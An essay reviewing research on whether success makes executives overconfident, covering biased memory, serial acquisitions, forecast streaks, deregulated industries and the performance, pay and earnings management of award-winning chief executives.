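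A third of the managers predicted that they would finish in the top fifth, and only about a tenth predicted the bottom fifth. Of all the managers, 47% did worse than they predicted and 17% did better. Bad luck can spoil a sensible prediction, so this does not prove overconfidence, and the researchers therefore compared the predictions with what each manager's own record implied. Among the 77 managers with a long enough history, 48% predicted a higher fifth than their past results supported and 21% a lower one.

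They then built a learning model similar to Gervais and Odean's but without the bias, in which managers use Bayes' rule to work out which of five levels of ability they have. In this model, two years of results are enough to correct even fairly extreme overconfidence. The real managers did not correct their overconfidence in that time, and 47% of those with more than two years in the job were overconfident by the model's standard. Of all the managers, 45% were overconfident and 26% were underconfident.

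Huffman and colleagues found that private information explained little of the managers' overconfidence or underconfidence. Their model allowed for managers knowing things about their shops that the rankings did not yet reflect. They gave this information whatever form made the managers' predictions look most reasonable, and 43% still came out overconfident and 25% underconfident.

The managers' memories explained more. When they recalled their second-quarter rank, 56% placed themselves more than ten places too high and 24% more than ten places too low. On average, they remembered a rank more than 30 places too high, in a company of about 300 shops. Their memories still bore some relation to the truth, as managers with better ranks tended to remember better ranks. Errors were smallest and least lopsided when managers recalled a bonus that depended on the results of all the shops in an area.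 This suggests that the managers were protecting their view of themselves, since general optimism should have inflated their memory of the area's results just as much.

Managers with flattering memories of their performance were also more likely to make overconfident predictions. Once the researchers controlled for the rank a manager remembered, the true second-quarter rank was only weakly linked to the prediction, and the link was statistically uncertain. The managers seem to have based their predictions mainly on the performance they remembered.

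Faulty memory can also keep people overconfident despite feedback, even when they weigh their successes fairly. Suppose the low-ability executive with five successes and five failures remembers two of the failures as successes, and so believes they have seven successes and three failures. Even if they weigh this evidence without bias, they put their chance of having high ability at 49% instead of 15%. If they keep remembering more than about a fifth of their failures as successes, and trust their memory, experience will make them more certain that they have high ability instead of correcting the error.

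Huffman and colleagues added memory to their own model of managers' predictions. They used the recall data to estimate how often managers who had placed in one fifth of the ranking remembered placing in another. The model allowed for managers who remembered accurately, those who trusted a flattering memory and those who knew their memory was flattering and adjusted for it. In the version that fitted best, these groups made up 29%, 40% and 31% of managers. The remaining errors were split almost evenly, with 24% of managers overconfident and 23% underconfident, and the gap between the model and the real predictions shrank by about a third. The researchers had put each manager into the group that best matched that manager's prediction, which was bound to improve the fit. But the model still did better than the versions without memory when they put everyone into the group that fitted worst.

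*Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence* (Fernbach and Walters, 2021) reports three studies of about 900 investors who, like shop managers, remembered their past performance as better than it was. In two of the studies, investors recalled their most important recent trades and then looked up the real returns. Those with more flattering memories were more overconfident and traded more often. Some investors inflated the returns on trades they remembered and some forgot their bad trades, and each kind of error was independently associated with greater overconfidence. Conlon notes that research on self-control has also found biased memories alongside biased expectations.

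These results don't prove that flattering memories cause overconfidence. People who badly want to feel competent might distort both their memories and their predictions, and Huffman and colleagues accept that either explanation fits their results. They do cite a 2020 experiment by Zimmermann in which people remembered feedback on an ability test accurately straight afterwards but had a biased memory of it a month later. People apparently take in bad news at first and forget it over time. A board may review a merger years after it closed, which leaves the chief executive plenty of time to forget bad news about it.

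The shop study is less worrying for executives who really have succeeded. The managers at the very top of the second-quarter ranking remembered their results accurately. They had hardly any room to remember a better result, and they erred only slightly in the other direction. Flattering memory was mostly found among managers who had done worse, so it explains how overconfidence persists after disappointment better than how success creates it. The study also could not detect overconfidence in the best performers, because a manager who belonged in the top fifth had no higher fifth to predict. For them, the danger is taking too much credit for results they remember accurately, and the researchers did not ask the managers what had caused their results.

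The overconfident managers performed about as well as the others, though they tended to hire fewer assistant managers and gave employees less discretion in an experiment on delegation. Relying too much on one's own judgment may do little harm in a shop with about 14 employees, where the owner sets the targets and managers are ranked at least every three months, but a chief executive has more freedom and gets feedback much more slowly.

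## What executives do after a run of success

Buying another company is one of the most expensive ways for a chief executive to act on overconfidence. Much of the evidence on what executives do after a success comes from takeovers, because researchers know when a company announced its bid, how much it offered and how investors reacted. The rest comes mainly from earnings forecasts and industries whose rules suddenly changed.

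### Paying more for acquisitions

Hayward and Hambrick (1997) studied 106 large acquisitions to see whether hubris helps explain why some buyers pay such high premiums. They had no direct measure of the executives' confidence, so they used three indirect signs: the buyer's recent performance, recent press praise for its chief executive, and the chief executive's pay relative to that of the next-highest-paid executive, which they took as a measure of self-importance. Each sign was associated with higher premiums, as was a score combining all three. Buyers' shareholders lost money on average, and they lost more when the signs of hubris were stronger. Xu's doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Overconfidence* (2024), cites the study as evidence that hubristic executives overpay and leave their shareholders poorer.

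Hayward and Hambrick came unusually close to testing every step from success to overconfidence to a costly decision, since they observed success, praise and the decision in the same companies. But they had to assume the overconfidence. A successful company can also afford a higher premium, especially if it pays with its own shares while they are overpriced. If the shares are priced 20% above what they are worth, an offer of $1.3 billion in shares costs the buyer about $1.08 billion. Investors who suspect the shares are overpriced may mark them down when they hear of the bid, and the fall then looks like a reaction to overpaying.

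### First deals and later deals

In *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?*, Billett and Qian (2008) followed individual chief executives from their first acquisition through later ones. They judged each deal by the abnormal return on the buyer's shares when it was announced, meaning the part of the return not explained by market movements. According to Newswise, they used deals by public companies between 1980 and 2002. First acquisitions left the buyer's value essentially unchanged, while later ones reduced it by 1.5% on average.

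Executives whose earlier acquisitions had gone well were more likely to buy again, but their later deals still lost money. Billett and Qian thought the earlier results were probably due to chance, and that some executives credited their own skill and went on to make more acquisitions.

An executive might also knowingly make bad acquisitions, because running a bigger company brings more pay and prestige. But that executive would have no reason to buy the company's shares shortly before a deal that would lower their price. Billett and Qian found that executives bought more shares, net of sales, before their later deals than before their first. The potential loss may have been trivial to them, since a 1.5% fall on $1 million of shares costs only $15,000. Still, they could have avoided it by waiting until after the announcement to buy, so they probably believed in the deals, unless they were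 buying to reassure investors.

The 1.5% may understate the damage. Billett and Qian found that investors come to expect more deals from executives who have already made some, and that share prices reflect this in advance. If investors think a harmful deal is 50% likely, about half of the harm is in the price before the announcement, so the price falls by only the other half when the deal is announced.

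It is harder to tell whether success changed anyone, because Billett and Qian's averages could arise even if it didn't. Suppose that of 100 chief executives, 60 are careful and 40 have always been overconfident. The careful ones make one deal each and gain 1% from it, while the overconfident ones make several deals each and lose 1.5% every time. This produces the same averages as Billett and Qian's, which are zero for first deals, because the gains and losses cancel out, and −1.5% for later deals, because only the overconfident executives make any.

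In *Acquisitions, Overconfident Managers and Self-attribution Bias*, Petmezas and Doukas (2007) found that companies making five or more acquisitions within three years earned less from those deals than companies earned from their first deals. They accounted for companies choosing whether to become frequent buyers, and found no evidence that this choice explained the result. Merger waves, industry shocks and the state of the economy did not explain it either. They used executives' dealings in their own companies' shares as a second measure of overconfidence. Overconfident buyers had lower returns at the announcement and did poorly in the long run.

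This makes a fixed difference between executives a less likely explanation, but the correction works only if the researchers have correctly modelled why some companies buy others so often. Treating five deals in three years as a sign of overconfidence also assumes part of what they wanted to show, since a company may have good reasons to buy several small competitors quickly.

### Could learning explain the falling returns?

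Richard Roll proposed the hubris hypothesis in 1986 but later helped argue that returns falling from deal to deal are poor evidence for it. In *Learning, hubris and corporate serial acquisitions*, Aktas, de Bodt and Roll (2009) used a theoretical model to show that returns should also fall if executives are rational and learn from experience.

The winner's curse suggests one way this could happen. Suppose a target has a market price of $100 million and would be worth $110 million to the buyer. An inexperienced buyer knows its valuations are unreliable, so it bids only $102 million. It gains $8 million if it wins, but it wins one time in five, so it averages $1.6 million per attempt. After several deals, it can value targets accurately enough to bid $108 million. It now gains only $2 million when it wins, but it wins nine times in ten, so it averages $1.8 million per attempt. The gain on each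 completed deal has fallen by three-quarters, even though the buyer has become better at acquisitions.

In this example returns fall towards zero but not below it. The later deals in Billett and Qian's study lost money, and a well-informed buyer acting for shareholders would have stopped making them. The executives' share purchases don't prove that they were overconfident, because someone who had become better at acquisitions would buy more shares too. But if the executives had improved, investors should have welcomed the deals.

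Aktas and his co-authors had already looked at real deals in *Corporate serial acquisitions* (2007), which confirmed that returns fall on average over a series of acquisitions. But while returns fell for executives who seemed rational, they rose for those who seemed prone to hubris. If each success made executives more overconfident, one would expect the opposite. Perhaps the hubristic executives paid far too much at first and then corrected themselves. A later test by Aktas and colleagues, *Serial acquirer bidding* (2011), supports this. It found that in acquisitions of large American public companies, both kinds of executive adjusted their bids in response to how investors had reacted to their previous deals.

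Li, Chen and Liu (2017), in *Does learning offset hubris in serial acquisitions?*, describe the evidence as contradictory and argue from international data that the learning and hubris explanations can be reconciled. That seems plausible, since an executive can learn to value targets better and still overrate the result. But it means we can infer little from falling returns alone about whether success has made an executive overconfident.

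### Less accurate forecasts after a run of accurate ones

Forecasts offer a cleaner test because companies publish their real earnings within months, so researchers can measure a forecast's error, and the forecaster makes another the next quarter. Hilary and Menzly (2006), in *Does Past Success Lead Analysts to Become Overconfident?*, studied financial analysts, who predict the earnings of companies they follow. Analysts who had been more accurate than the median analyst over the previous four quarters were less accurate in their next forecast and moved further from the consensus of other analysts.

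Regression to the mean would explain some loss of accuracy, because analysts who have just had four good quarters have probably been lucky, but it does not explain why they moved away from the consensus. Overconfidence explains both if successful analysts start to rely too heavily on their own information.

Suppose an analyst's own research suggests earnings of $1.20 a share, while the consensus is $1.00. If the two estimates are equally reliable and their errors are unrelated, the best forecast is halfway between them, at $1.10. An analyst who has been right all year might give their own research three-quarters of the weight and predict $1.15. That forecast is further from the consensus, and an analyst who always used those weights would make errors about 12% larger than necessary.

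Hilary and Hsu (2011), in *Endogenous overconfidence in managerial forecasts*, found the same pattern in managers who forecast their own companies' earnings. After four quarters of accurate predictions, they became less accurate and departed further from analysts' consensus. According to HKUST (2012), the study used 5,768 forecasts from 1994 to 2007. When a manager's streak of accurate forecasts was one standard deviation longer, the error in the next forecast was larger by 14% of the median error. Managers on a streak also made more precise forecasts as their accuracy fell, which Moore and Healy call overprecision.

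Hilary and Hsu's study gives the best evidence, among the studies of executives here, that success changes people. A manager who had always been overconfident would make overprecise forecasts with or without a streak, but Hilary and Hsu found that the error varied with recent success. They argue that a poor forecast then lowers confidence. This fits the learning model with a slight bias, in which frequent failures eventually correct the forecaster.

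Another possible explanation is that some managers hit their forecasts by adjusting the accounts, and their streaks end when there is nothing left to adjust. Hilary and Hsu claim that managers on a streak forecast less accurately than their own skill and circumstances would otherwise allow, so the result depends on how well the researchers could estimate that skill. They do not claim that these managers forecast worse than everyone else, since a skilled manager may be overconfident and still more accurate than most.

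Investors and analysts seem to notice the problem. When a manager's streak was one standard deviation longer, the share price responded about 40% less to a new forecast, and analysts responded more than 50% less. The forecast misleads fewer people when they discount it, but their doubt doesn't protect a company whose manager uses the same forecast to decide how many people to hire.

### Keeping to a formula after the rules change

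Successful companies tend to keep their strategies. *The Paradox of Success* (Audia, Locke and Smith, 2000) reviews earlier studies of hospitals, chipmakers, radio stations and other businesses in which good performance made strategic change less likely. Keeping the same strategy is usually sensible, because a company gets better at what it does by repeating it. Audia and colleagues wanted to know what happens when the conditions that made the strategy work disappear.

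The study used the deregulation of two American industries. Until October 1978, a federal board controlled airline prices and decided which airlines could enter or leave the market. Airlines competed mostly by adding flights and improving service. After deregulation, some began to route passengers through hubs or sell basic service at low fares. Trucking went through a similar change in 1980. The sample contained 25 airlines and 125 trucking companies, each with about five years of data before deregulation and five after.

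For each industry, the researchers chose seven indicators of strategy that they expected deregulation to change, such as an airline's marketing expenses per mile or a trucking company's average length of haul. They counted a company as persistent if these figures varied little in the five years after deregulation. They measured past success by profit as a share of sales, compared with the industry median.

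More successful companies changed less. An airline whose past performance was one standard deviation higher was 0.83 standard deviations more persistent, and the figure for trucking companies was 0.24, after allowing for size, range of business and a change of chief executive. Greater persistence was associated with a larger drop in performance, by 0.82 standard deviations for airlines and 0.13 for trucking companies, although the trucking result was statistically borderline.

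The second finding is weaker than it looks because Audia and colleagues did not control for each company's performance before deregulation when they estimated how much persistence reduced performance. The companies that persisted had also been the most profitable, so their performance was likely to fall the most through regression to the mean alone.

A rough check using the paper's correlations suggests that much of the apparent harm from persistence could be regression to the mean. The correlation between persistence and the change in performance was −0.39 for airlines and −0.12 for trucking companies. Holding past performance constant shrinks these figures to about −0.21 and −0.01. With only 25 airlines, a correlation of −0.21 could easily be chance, and the trucking correlation is almost zero. This check ignores company size and the other factors that the researchers controlled for. Audia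 and colleagues also cite studies of railways, savings and loan associations and colleges that did worse when they kept their old strategies after a major change, but those studies did not examine whether past success was the reason.

#### The laboratory study

Audia and colleagues then did an experiment in which 168 final-year university students each ran a simulated mobile phone company for 13 "years", starting with 7% of the regional market and aiming for 25%. For the first eight years, the way to grow was to enter new regions, buy radio capacity and spend heavily on advertising and sales staff. Then the government opened the regions to competition and the market's growth slowed. Extra advertising and sales staff brought in few new customers, and the best strategies were to cut prices and form alliances.

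The researchers randomly assigned students to low, moderate or high success, and created these differences by giving the more successful groups detailed tips about the early strategy. After the change, students who had been more successful kept increasing their advertising and sales staff by more (an effect of 0.40 standard deviations). Operating profits fell further for students who persisted more (an effect of 0.74).

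At the end of the game, most students agreed that the regulator had made decisions affecting the whole industry, and those who agreed more strongly were no less likely to persist, so missing the news does not explain their persistence. Success had made students more satisfied, more confident in their strategy and their own ability, and more ambitious. Once the researchers accounted for these attitudes and for the information students sought, the remaining effect of past success fell to 0.12 and could have been due to chance.

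Students could use company money to buy $25,000 reports from executives who had supported their character's ideas or from executives who had questioned his judgment. Successful students bought about as many reports as the others, but fewer from the critics. A chief executive who reads many reports may therefore still be poorly informed if success has changed whose opinions they want to hear.

The experiment's random assignment fixes one weakness of the industry study, because the successful students were not a different kind of person to begin with. But they had also received more advice about the old strategy, and they may have stuck to it because they trusted the advice. A better design would have given everyone the same advice and varied the results by luck. The link between persistence and falling profits is weak evidence about real markets, since the researchers wrote the formulas that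 made the old strategy fail. They also caution against applying results from students to executives, and say it is unclear whether the findings hold in high-technology industries, where change is continuous.

### Moving beyond what one knows

Success can also make people more adventurous. Xu's thesis includes a study of venture capitalists, who raise money from investors to buy stakes in young companies. Some had a previous fund that took an unusually high number of companies public compared with other funds founded in the same year. In their next fund, these venture capitalists were more likely to invest in companies outside their expertise, and the new fund did relatively worse.

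Xu notes that this contradicts the theory that good performance makes people persist. The two findings may be compatible if executives can become overconfident about different things. An airline executive who credits a particular strategy will repeat it, while an investor who credits their own judgment will expect that judgment to work in any industry. If so, we cannot predict what an executive will do after a success without knowing what they think caused it.

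The fall in performance was larger when the venture capitalist had contributed little to the earlier success, for example by joining only in the last round of investment. Xu takes this as a sign of self-attribution, since free riders who take credit for a success are making a bigger mistake than people who earned it. But regression to the mean also predicts a larger fall for free riders, because they owed more of their earlier success to luck and to other people. The move outside their expertise is better evidence, because regression to the mean doesn't cause anyone to choose different investments. However, a successful fund usually attracts more money for the next one, so the venture capitalist may have run out of good companies in familiar fields.

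Personality probably also affects the response. *Why Narcissistic CEOs Take Bigger Risks When Business Is Booming* (Steimer, 2025) describes research by Kavusan and colleagues on narcissistic chief executives whose companies exceed their performance targets. Narcissism, a craving for admiration, is different from overconfidence, but the research suggests that similar success can lead to a risky acquisition at one company and caution at another.

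### Overconfident executives whose companies do well

Even if success makes executives overconfident, their companies need not suffer. *CEO overconfidence and firm performance*, a meta-analysis by Miao, Coombs and colleagues (2025), found that companies with more overconfident chief executives perform better. The link was stronger in cultures that value assertiveness and performance and are comfortable with uncertainty, and weaker in those that put more weight on the group or accept large differences in power. Overconfidence was linked to performance partly through entrepreneurial orientation, a readiness to innovate, take risks and move before competitors. *Governance beyond borders*, a meta-analysis of 116 effect sizes from around the world by Agarwal, Edacherian and colleagues (2025), also stresses national context and calls the effects of executive overconfidence ambiguous.

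Overconfident chief executives can lose money on mergers, as the studies of takeovers suggest, and make more than that elsewhere. Xu cites research linking them to greater innovation, for instance. An executive who overestimates the odds may fund ten research projects that a realist would reject, and one big success can pay for the other nine. The executive was still wrong about the odds on each project, but the company does well because realists who fear for their jobs may turn down risks that shareholders would want them to take.

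The link could also run the other way. If success makes executives overconfident, overconfident executives will tend to be found at successful companies, even if their overconfidence does some harm. The common option measure makes this problem worse, because researchers who use it can class executives as overconfident only if the share price has already risen a lot. Some of the positive link between overconfidence and performance may therefore come from the way researchers measure overconfidence. Pooling more of these studies in a meta-analysis does not remove the problem.

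#### Moving early in a wave of acquisitions

Overconfidence may also improve the decisions themselves in some situations. *When Overconfident CEOs Deliver Higher Returns* (Xu, Haleblian and colleagues, 2026) examines acquisition waves, in which many companies in an industry buy others within a few years, often after a technological or regulatory shock. The first buyers have more targets to choose from and pay lower prices. Executives who underrate the risks and spend less time investigating a target should be among these first buyers. Xu and colleagues found that overconfident chief executives did buy earlier in these waves and earned higher returns.

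The version in Xu's thesis covers 625 acquisitions in 28 waves between 1992 and 2018. It classes chief executives as overconfident if the gains on their unexercised options, relative to the share price, were in the top quarter that year. These executives bought earlier in a wave than others did, by 8.8% of its length, or about four months in a four-year wave. Their companies' abnormal returns in the week around the announcement were 2.2 percentage points higher. Outside waves, overconfident executives did about as well as others.

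These executives probably weren't just more able, since Kaplan and colleagues found that executives who hold on to their options score lower on general ability. But speed explains only about a fifth of their advantage in returns, which fell from 2.2 to 1.8 points when Xu accounted for how early each company bought. The effect of experience is also unclear. In the thesis, overconfidence helped executives less if their companies had made more acquisitions before the wave, because established procedures slowed them down. The published article, which counts only large and related acquisitions, reports that this experience made overconfident executives even faster and raised their returns.

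Xu could also identify a wave only in hindsight. A period of up to six years counted as a wave only if its peak year had at least twice as many acquisitions as its first or last year. An executive who buys at the start cannot know whether others will follow. If they don't, the deal falls outside any wave, where Xu found no advantage for overconfident executives.

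## Whether award-winning chief executives do worse, or only return to average

Award judges pick chief executives after unusually good results, so regression to the mean should make their next results worse even if the executives haven't changed. To show that fame harms award winners, researchers first have to estimate how much of the decline regression to the mean explains.

Suppose a company's yearly result, in points above or below average, is its chief executive's skill plus luck. Half of all executives have skill worth +10 points and the other half −10. Luck adds or subtracts 10 points with equal probability. A quarter of the executives will then score +20, half will score 0 and a quarter will score −20. A magazine gives awards to everyone at +20, all of whom are skilled and were lucky that year. The next year they are just as skilled, but only half are lucky again, so half score +20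 and half score 0. Their average falls from +20 to +10, although none of them has become lazy or overconfident.

In this example, skill and luck contribute equally to the variance of results, which is the usual measure of how widely they spread. When skill and luck both follow a bell curve, the general rule is:

expected next result = average + (skill's share of the variance) × (this result − average)

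Someone 20 points above average could expect to be 16 points above next time if skill accounted for 80% of the variance, but only 4 points above if it accounted for 20%. The rule assumes that skill stays the same and that this year's luck is unrelated to next year's.

The *Sports Illustrated* jinx is probably a return to average. Athletes tend to reach the cover after the best few weeks of their careers, so fans who compare the weeks before and after will see a slump that the magazine did not cause. Malmendier and Tate mention similar beliefs about performers who disappoint after a brilliant debut and scientists who produce little after a Nobel Prize.

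Comparing winners with their own past therefore can't show that awards do harm. It is better to compare them with chief executives who did equally well but didn't win. If the non-winners fall from 20 points to 10 while the winners fall from 20 to 7, regression to the mean accounts for 10 points of the winners' decline, and only the other 3 need another explanation.

### Finding the executives who nearly won

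Malmendier and Tate compiled a list of national awards given to chief executives between 1975 and 2002. The awards came from ten sources, and most were from the magazines *Business Week* and *Financial World*. Their data on executives' pay and careers began in 1992, so the main comparisons cover 264 awards from that year on.

The winners' companies were typically about thirteen times as large by market value as those of other chief executives. Their return on assets (profit plus interest paid, as a share of everything the company owns) was 10%, compared with 5% for the others. Comparing winners with all other executives would have confused the effect of winning with a return to average, because the others had no extreme results to fall back from.

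The researchers instead built a matched comparison, which pairs each winner with a non-winner who had looked about equally likely to win. They started with a statistical model that estimated every chief executive's chance of winning in each month when an organisation gave an award. The model used:

- the company's size, industry and share price relative to its accounting value
- its share returns over four stretches of the previous three years
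- the executive's age, sex and years in the job
- the year and the award, since some awards had many more winners than others

Other things being equal, a company 2.7 times as large as another had about three times the odds of having a winner. High recent returns and experience also raised the odds. Women had about three times the odds of otherwise similar men, though only four women won. This fits the later finding that journalists favour demographically unusual executives.

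Malmendier and Tate then matched each winner with the executive whose predicted chance of winning was closest among those who did not win that month. A winner with a predicted chance of 12%, for example, might be matched with someone at 11.8%. The same executive could be matched with several winners.

The head of a giant company with fairly good returns can have the same chance of winning as the head of a smaller one whose shares have soared. Malmendier and Tate therefore checked whether winners and their matches were also alike in each respect. Of the nine characteristics of companies and executives in the model, seven differed clearly between winners and all other executives. Between winners and their matches, only the share return from three years to one year before the award differed at the usual 5% standard of statistical significance. Winners had also been in the job about a year longer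 than their matches, a borderline difference.

They also compared the groups on 15 things the model had not used, including sales, return on assets, pay and the executive's shareholding, and found no significant differences. The groups were still not identical. Before the award, winners earned $13.3 million on average and their matches earned $10.1 million, though chance could explain a gap that large in a sample of this size. Matching each winner with two, three or four executives instead of one gave similar results. So did two methods that used all the non-winners, one giving more weight to likely winners and the other adjusting for each executive's chance of winning.

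### What happened to the shares

The researchers used the three years before each award to estimate how closely the company's shares followed the market and by how much they usually beat it. They counted any later departure from that pattern as an abnormal return. The last column of the table comes from a second version of the comparison, in which they matched executives directly on each characteristic and corrected for the remaining differences.

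| Time after the award | Winners | Matched executives | Gap | Gap in the second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | −18.3% | −10.1% | −8.2 points | +2.4 points (could be chance) |
| Two years | −40.4% | −23.5% | −16.9 points | −7.7 points |
| Three years | −60.7% | −34.9% | −25.7 points | −14.7 points |

The method exaggerates the losses of 35% and 61% because it assumes that a company's past performance will continue. Suppose a company's shares beat the market by 30 percentage points in the three years before the award. If they only match the market over the next three years, the method records an abnormal return of about −30%. The same happens to any company that has just done unusually well, so the matched executives' losses are largely regression to the mean. Only the gap between the two groups is evidence about the effect of awards.

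An earlier study shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. *The Burden of Celebrity*, by Wade, Porac and colleagues, tracked the shares of large American companies after their chief executives won 186 medals, mostly bronze, in *Financial World*'s CEO of the Year contest between 1992 and 1996. By 240 days after the announcement, the shares had lost 8.2% relative to their own earlier pattern but gained 2.4% relative to the market, a gain that could be chance. The test had no matched comparison group, so the 8.2% loss may only reflect the end of a good run.

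The matched comparison may not fully rule out a return to average, because the groups differed clearly only in the past returns used as the benchmark. Winners' shares had risen by an average of 114% between three years and one year before the award, compared with 72% for the matched executives. The medians were 50% and 47%, so a few extreme cases caused the difference, but those cases also count in the averages in the table. This may be why the gap shrank so much in the second version.

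Malmendier and Tate also ran a test whose benchmark does not depend on past returns. They calculated the return on a hypothetical portfolio that bought the winners' shares and bet against the shares of their matches. After allowing for company size and other known influences on share returns, the portfolio lost about 0.5% a month, or roughly 18% over three years. The loss was statistically significant only when companies stayed in the portfolio for the full three years, and then only just. If anything, the loss was smaller when the portfolio kept companies whose award-winning executive had left, which suggests that the executive contributed to it.

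The estimated gap changed between versions of the work. It was about 4% a year in the March 2007 version, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Superstar CEO Curse*, and between 15% and 26% over three years in the 2008 working paper. The abstract of Malmendier and Tate's 2009 journal article reports the gap but gives no figure. Malmendier's *A "New" Paradigm in Corporate Finance* (2010) puts it at 12% to 20% over three years. This later, lower range is probably the better guide. For a company worth $10 billion, it would leave shareholders $1.2 billion to $2 billion worse off than if they had owned the matched executive's company.

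Investors did not see the decline coming. Malmendier and Tate found no share-price reaction in the eleven trading days around an award, and Wade and colleagues found a rise of about 0.25% the day after the news of a medal. If investors had known that awards lead to worse management, they would have marked the shares down at once. A slow fall could mean the companies got worse, or that investors had been too optimistic about famous executives and gradually changed their minds. Profits can help distinguish these explanations because they don't depend on investors' mood.

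### Profits fell, but the gap is uncertain

Winners' return on assets fell by 4.0 percentage points between the year before the award and the second full year after it, compared with 1.7 points for the matched executives. The difference of 2.3 points would matter a lot to a company that earns 10% on its assets, but it was not statistically significant because results varied so much between companies. Winners also did not do worse until the second full year. By the end of the first, their returns had fallen by 1.9 points and their matches' by 2.3.

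Malmendier and Tate thought the sample was too small to detect a real difference, so they also compared winners with all the other chief executives. That gap was 2.6 points and clearly significant. This comparison would normally be unfair to the winners, who had further to fall. But this measure showed little regression to the mean. Returns for executives in general fell by what works out at about 1.4 points, and the matched executives' returns fell hardly more. The argument is reasonable, although it relies on an imprecise estimate for the matched group. The evidence on profits points the same way as the evidence on shares but is too weak to confirm it.

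### Pay, books, boards and golf

The winners were paid more while their companies declined. Their total pay rose by 44% between the last financial year before the award and the end of the award year. The matched executives' pay did not increase significantly, and by then the winners' pay had grown by about $8.6 million more. Malmendier's later summary describes a rise from about $13 million to more than $18 million.

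The extra pay came in shares and options, while salaries and bonuses rose about equally in both groups. Malmendier and Tate think it more likely that the executives used their new standing to get more pay in a form that shareholders find harder to see than that boards were trying to improve incentives. A board might reasonably give a newly famous executive more shares to keep them focused on the company, but one would then expect it to cut fixed pay at least slightly, and boards did not.

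The next-highest-paid executives at the winners' companies did not share in the increase. Hayward and Hambrick, in their study of acquisition premiums, took the ratio of the chief executive's pay to these executives' pay as a sign of self-importance. The ratio rose more among winners than among their matches, but the difference was significant only in the short run. A board's decision to pay someone more is also weak evidence of that person's opinion of themselves.

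Malmendier and Tate also asked whether winners spent more time on activities outside the company. Few chief executives write books or sit on many boards, so the researchers couldn't compare matched pairs. They instead used statistical models that compared executives with different numbers of awards, allowing for lasting differences between companies.

Each year, about one chief executive in 270 published a book. Past award winners were nearly twice as likely to publish one, and those with three or more awards were more than three times as likely. Andrew Grove of the chipmaker Intel wrote three of the books in the sample, two on management and one about his early life. Winners were also about twice as likely to sit on five or more outside boards (6.8% against 3.2%), which corporate governance advisers consider too many for someone running a company.

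The researchers urged caution about these two results. The sample contained only 85 books, and several years of data on the same company are not independent evidence. Once they allowed for this, the results were generally no longer statistically significant.

Even if the results are real, publishers and boards may ask award winners more often, as MIT Sloan Management Review points out, so the winners may not have sought out distractions. Other companies have a reason to invite them onto their boards. *The value of reputation in outside director appointments* found that investors added about 2% to a company's value when an award-winning chief executive joined its board, although its shares did not later do better than expected.

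The golf evidence is even weaker. *Golf Digest* published chief executives' handicaps in 1998, 2000 and 2002, and award winners averaged 14.3, compared with 15.5 for the rest. A lower handicap means a better golfer, and better golfers have usually played more. But the difference was only borderline significant, and the researchers had too few years of data to see whether anyone's golf improved after winning an award, so the winners may already have been better golfers.

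### Hitting the forecast exactly

Investors react badly when a company's quarterly earnings fall short of what analysts predicted. An executive who is about to miss the forecast by a cent a share can sometimes make up the difference by delaying an expense or bringing forward a sale. Researchers call it earnings management when executives use accounting or timing choices like these to make reported profit hit a target. They can seldom see it directly, so they look for companies that meet the forecast exactly more often than chance would suggest.

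Malmendier and Tate examined more than 55,000 quarterly announcements. Executives with at least one award met the typical forecast exactly about 3.5 percentage points more often than executives with none, and for those with at least four awards the difference was over 10 points. The pattern held when the researchers compared the same executives before and after their awards. A first award raised the frequency by 3.7 points, the second and third had no clear further effect, and a fourth raised it by another 10 points.

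This is better evidence than the books or the golf that winners changed, because an executive who had always managed earnings would have done so before the award too. It is still indirect, because a company can also hit forecasts exactly more often by persuading analysts to lower them, which makes the executive look better without changing the accounts. An executive who wins a fourth award has also spent years under growing scrutiny, and that scrutiny, rather than the award, may have changed their behaviour.

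An executive who reports future profit early has to find more the next time. Fewer than one in ten announcements in the sample showed a loss, but once five years had passed since an executive's last award, losses were significantly more common than among executives who had never won. Malmendier and Tate suggest that winners keep up the appearance of superstar performance for as long as they can. This might help explain why the gap in return on assets took time to appear, although they did not test that.

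### Companies with strong and weak shareholder rights

If winners do worse because they take advantage of their new standing, the damage should be greatest where shareholders have the least power to stop them. Malmendier and Tate measured this power with an index that counts the rules protecting managers from a takeover. One such rule is a staggered board, where only some directors are up for election each year, so a hostile buyer cannot replace them all at once. They divided the winners into three groups by their companies' scores and matched each winner again, this time with someone from a company in the same group.

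| Gap between winners and matched executives | Strong shareholder rights | Middle group | Weak shareholder rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards in the share comparison | 68 | 81 | 103 |
| Share returns over three years | +6.6 points | −4.1 points | −22.9 points |
| Change in return on assets | +3.6 points | +1.7 points | −2.0 points |
| Change in total pay by the end of the award year | −$0.8 million | +$5.5 million | +$9.4 million |

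Only the figures for the weakly governed companies are statistically significant, and the return on assets figure lost significance when the researchers also matched on earlier return on assets. The extra books, outside board seats and exactly met forecasts were also concentrated in companies with weaker shareholder rights. The gap in golf handicaps was 1.8 strokes where those rights were weak and almost zero where they were strong.

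Malmendier and Tate go a little further than their evidence in a March 2009 summary, where they say that companies with strong shareholder rights do not decline when their executives win awards, and that the damage therefore looks avoidable. With 68 awards, the 6.6-point gain in the strong group has a margin of error of about 46 points either way, so these companies could have lost as much as the weakly governed ones without the study detecting it. The two methods that draw on all the non-winners gave mostly negative estimates for the strong group.

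One group can also show a significant effect and another none without the two differing significantly from each other. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the strong and weak groups differ by about 30 points over three years, with a margin of error of about 51 points. Over one year they differ by 24 points with a margin of 23, which is only just statistically significant by the usual test. Still, returns, profits and pay all worsen for shareholders in the same order across the three groups, which would be a surprising coincidence if governance made no difference.

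Companies with weak shareholder rights may have other things in common, such as age or a slow-changing industry, that make awards more harmful there. Matching within each group separates the effect of an award from the general effect of bad governance, but it cannot show which feature of those companies lets the damage happen.

### What matching cannot remove

Matching winners with executives who looked equally likely to win works well when the choice among them was close to random, but badly if the judges noticed something missing from the data that also affects later results. The model of who wins scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 means guessing from the overall rate of winning and 1 means perfect prediction. A large part of the judges' choice therefore came from chance or from information outside the model, and we don't know how much came from each.

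Malmendier and Tate argue that the judges are outsiders who rely on public information, much as researchers do. This argument is good for awards decided by magazine editors but weaker for awards in which other executives vote. Wade and colleagues describe *Financial World*'s contest as a yearly survey of more than 1,000 chief executives and analysts, some of whom sat on the candidates' boards or competed against them. The criteria included staff morale and the executive's contribution to industry and the community, which financial databases do not record.

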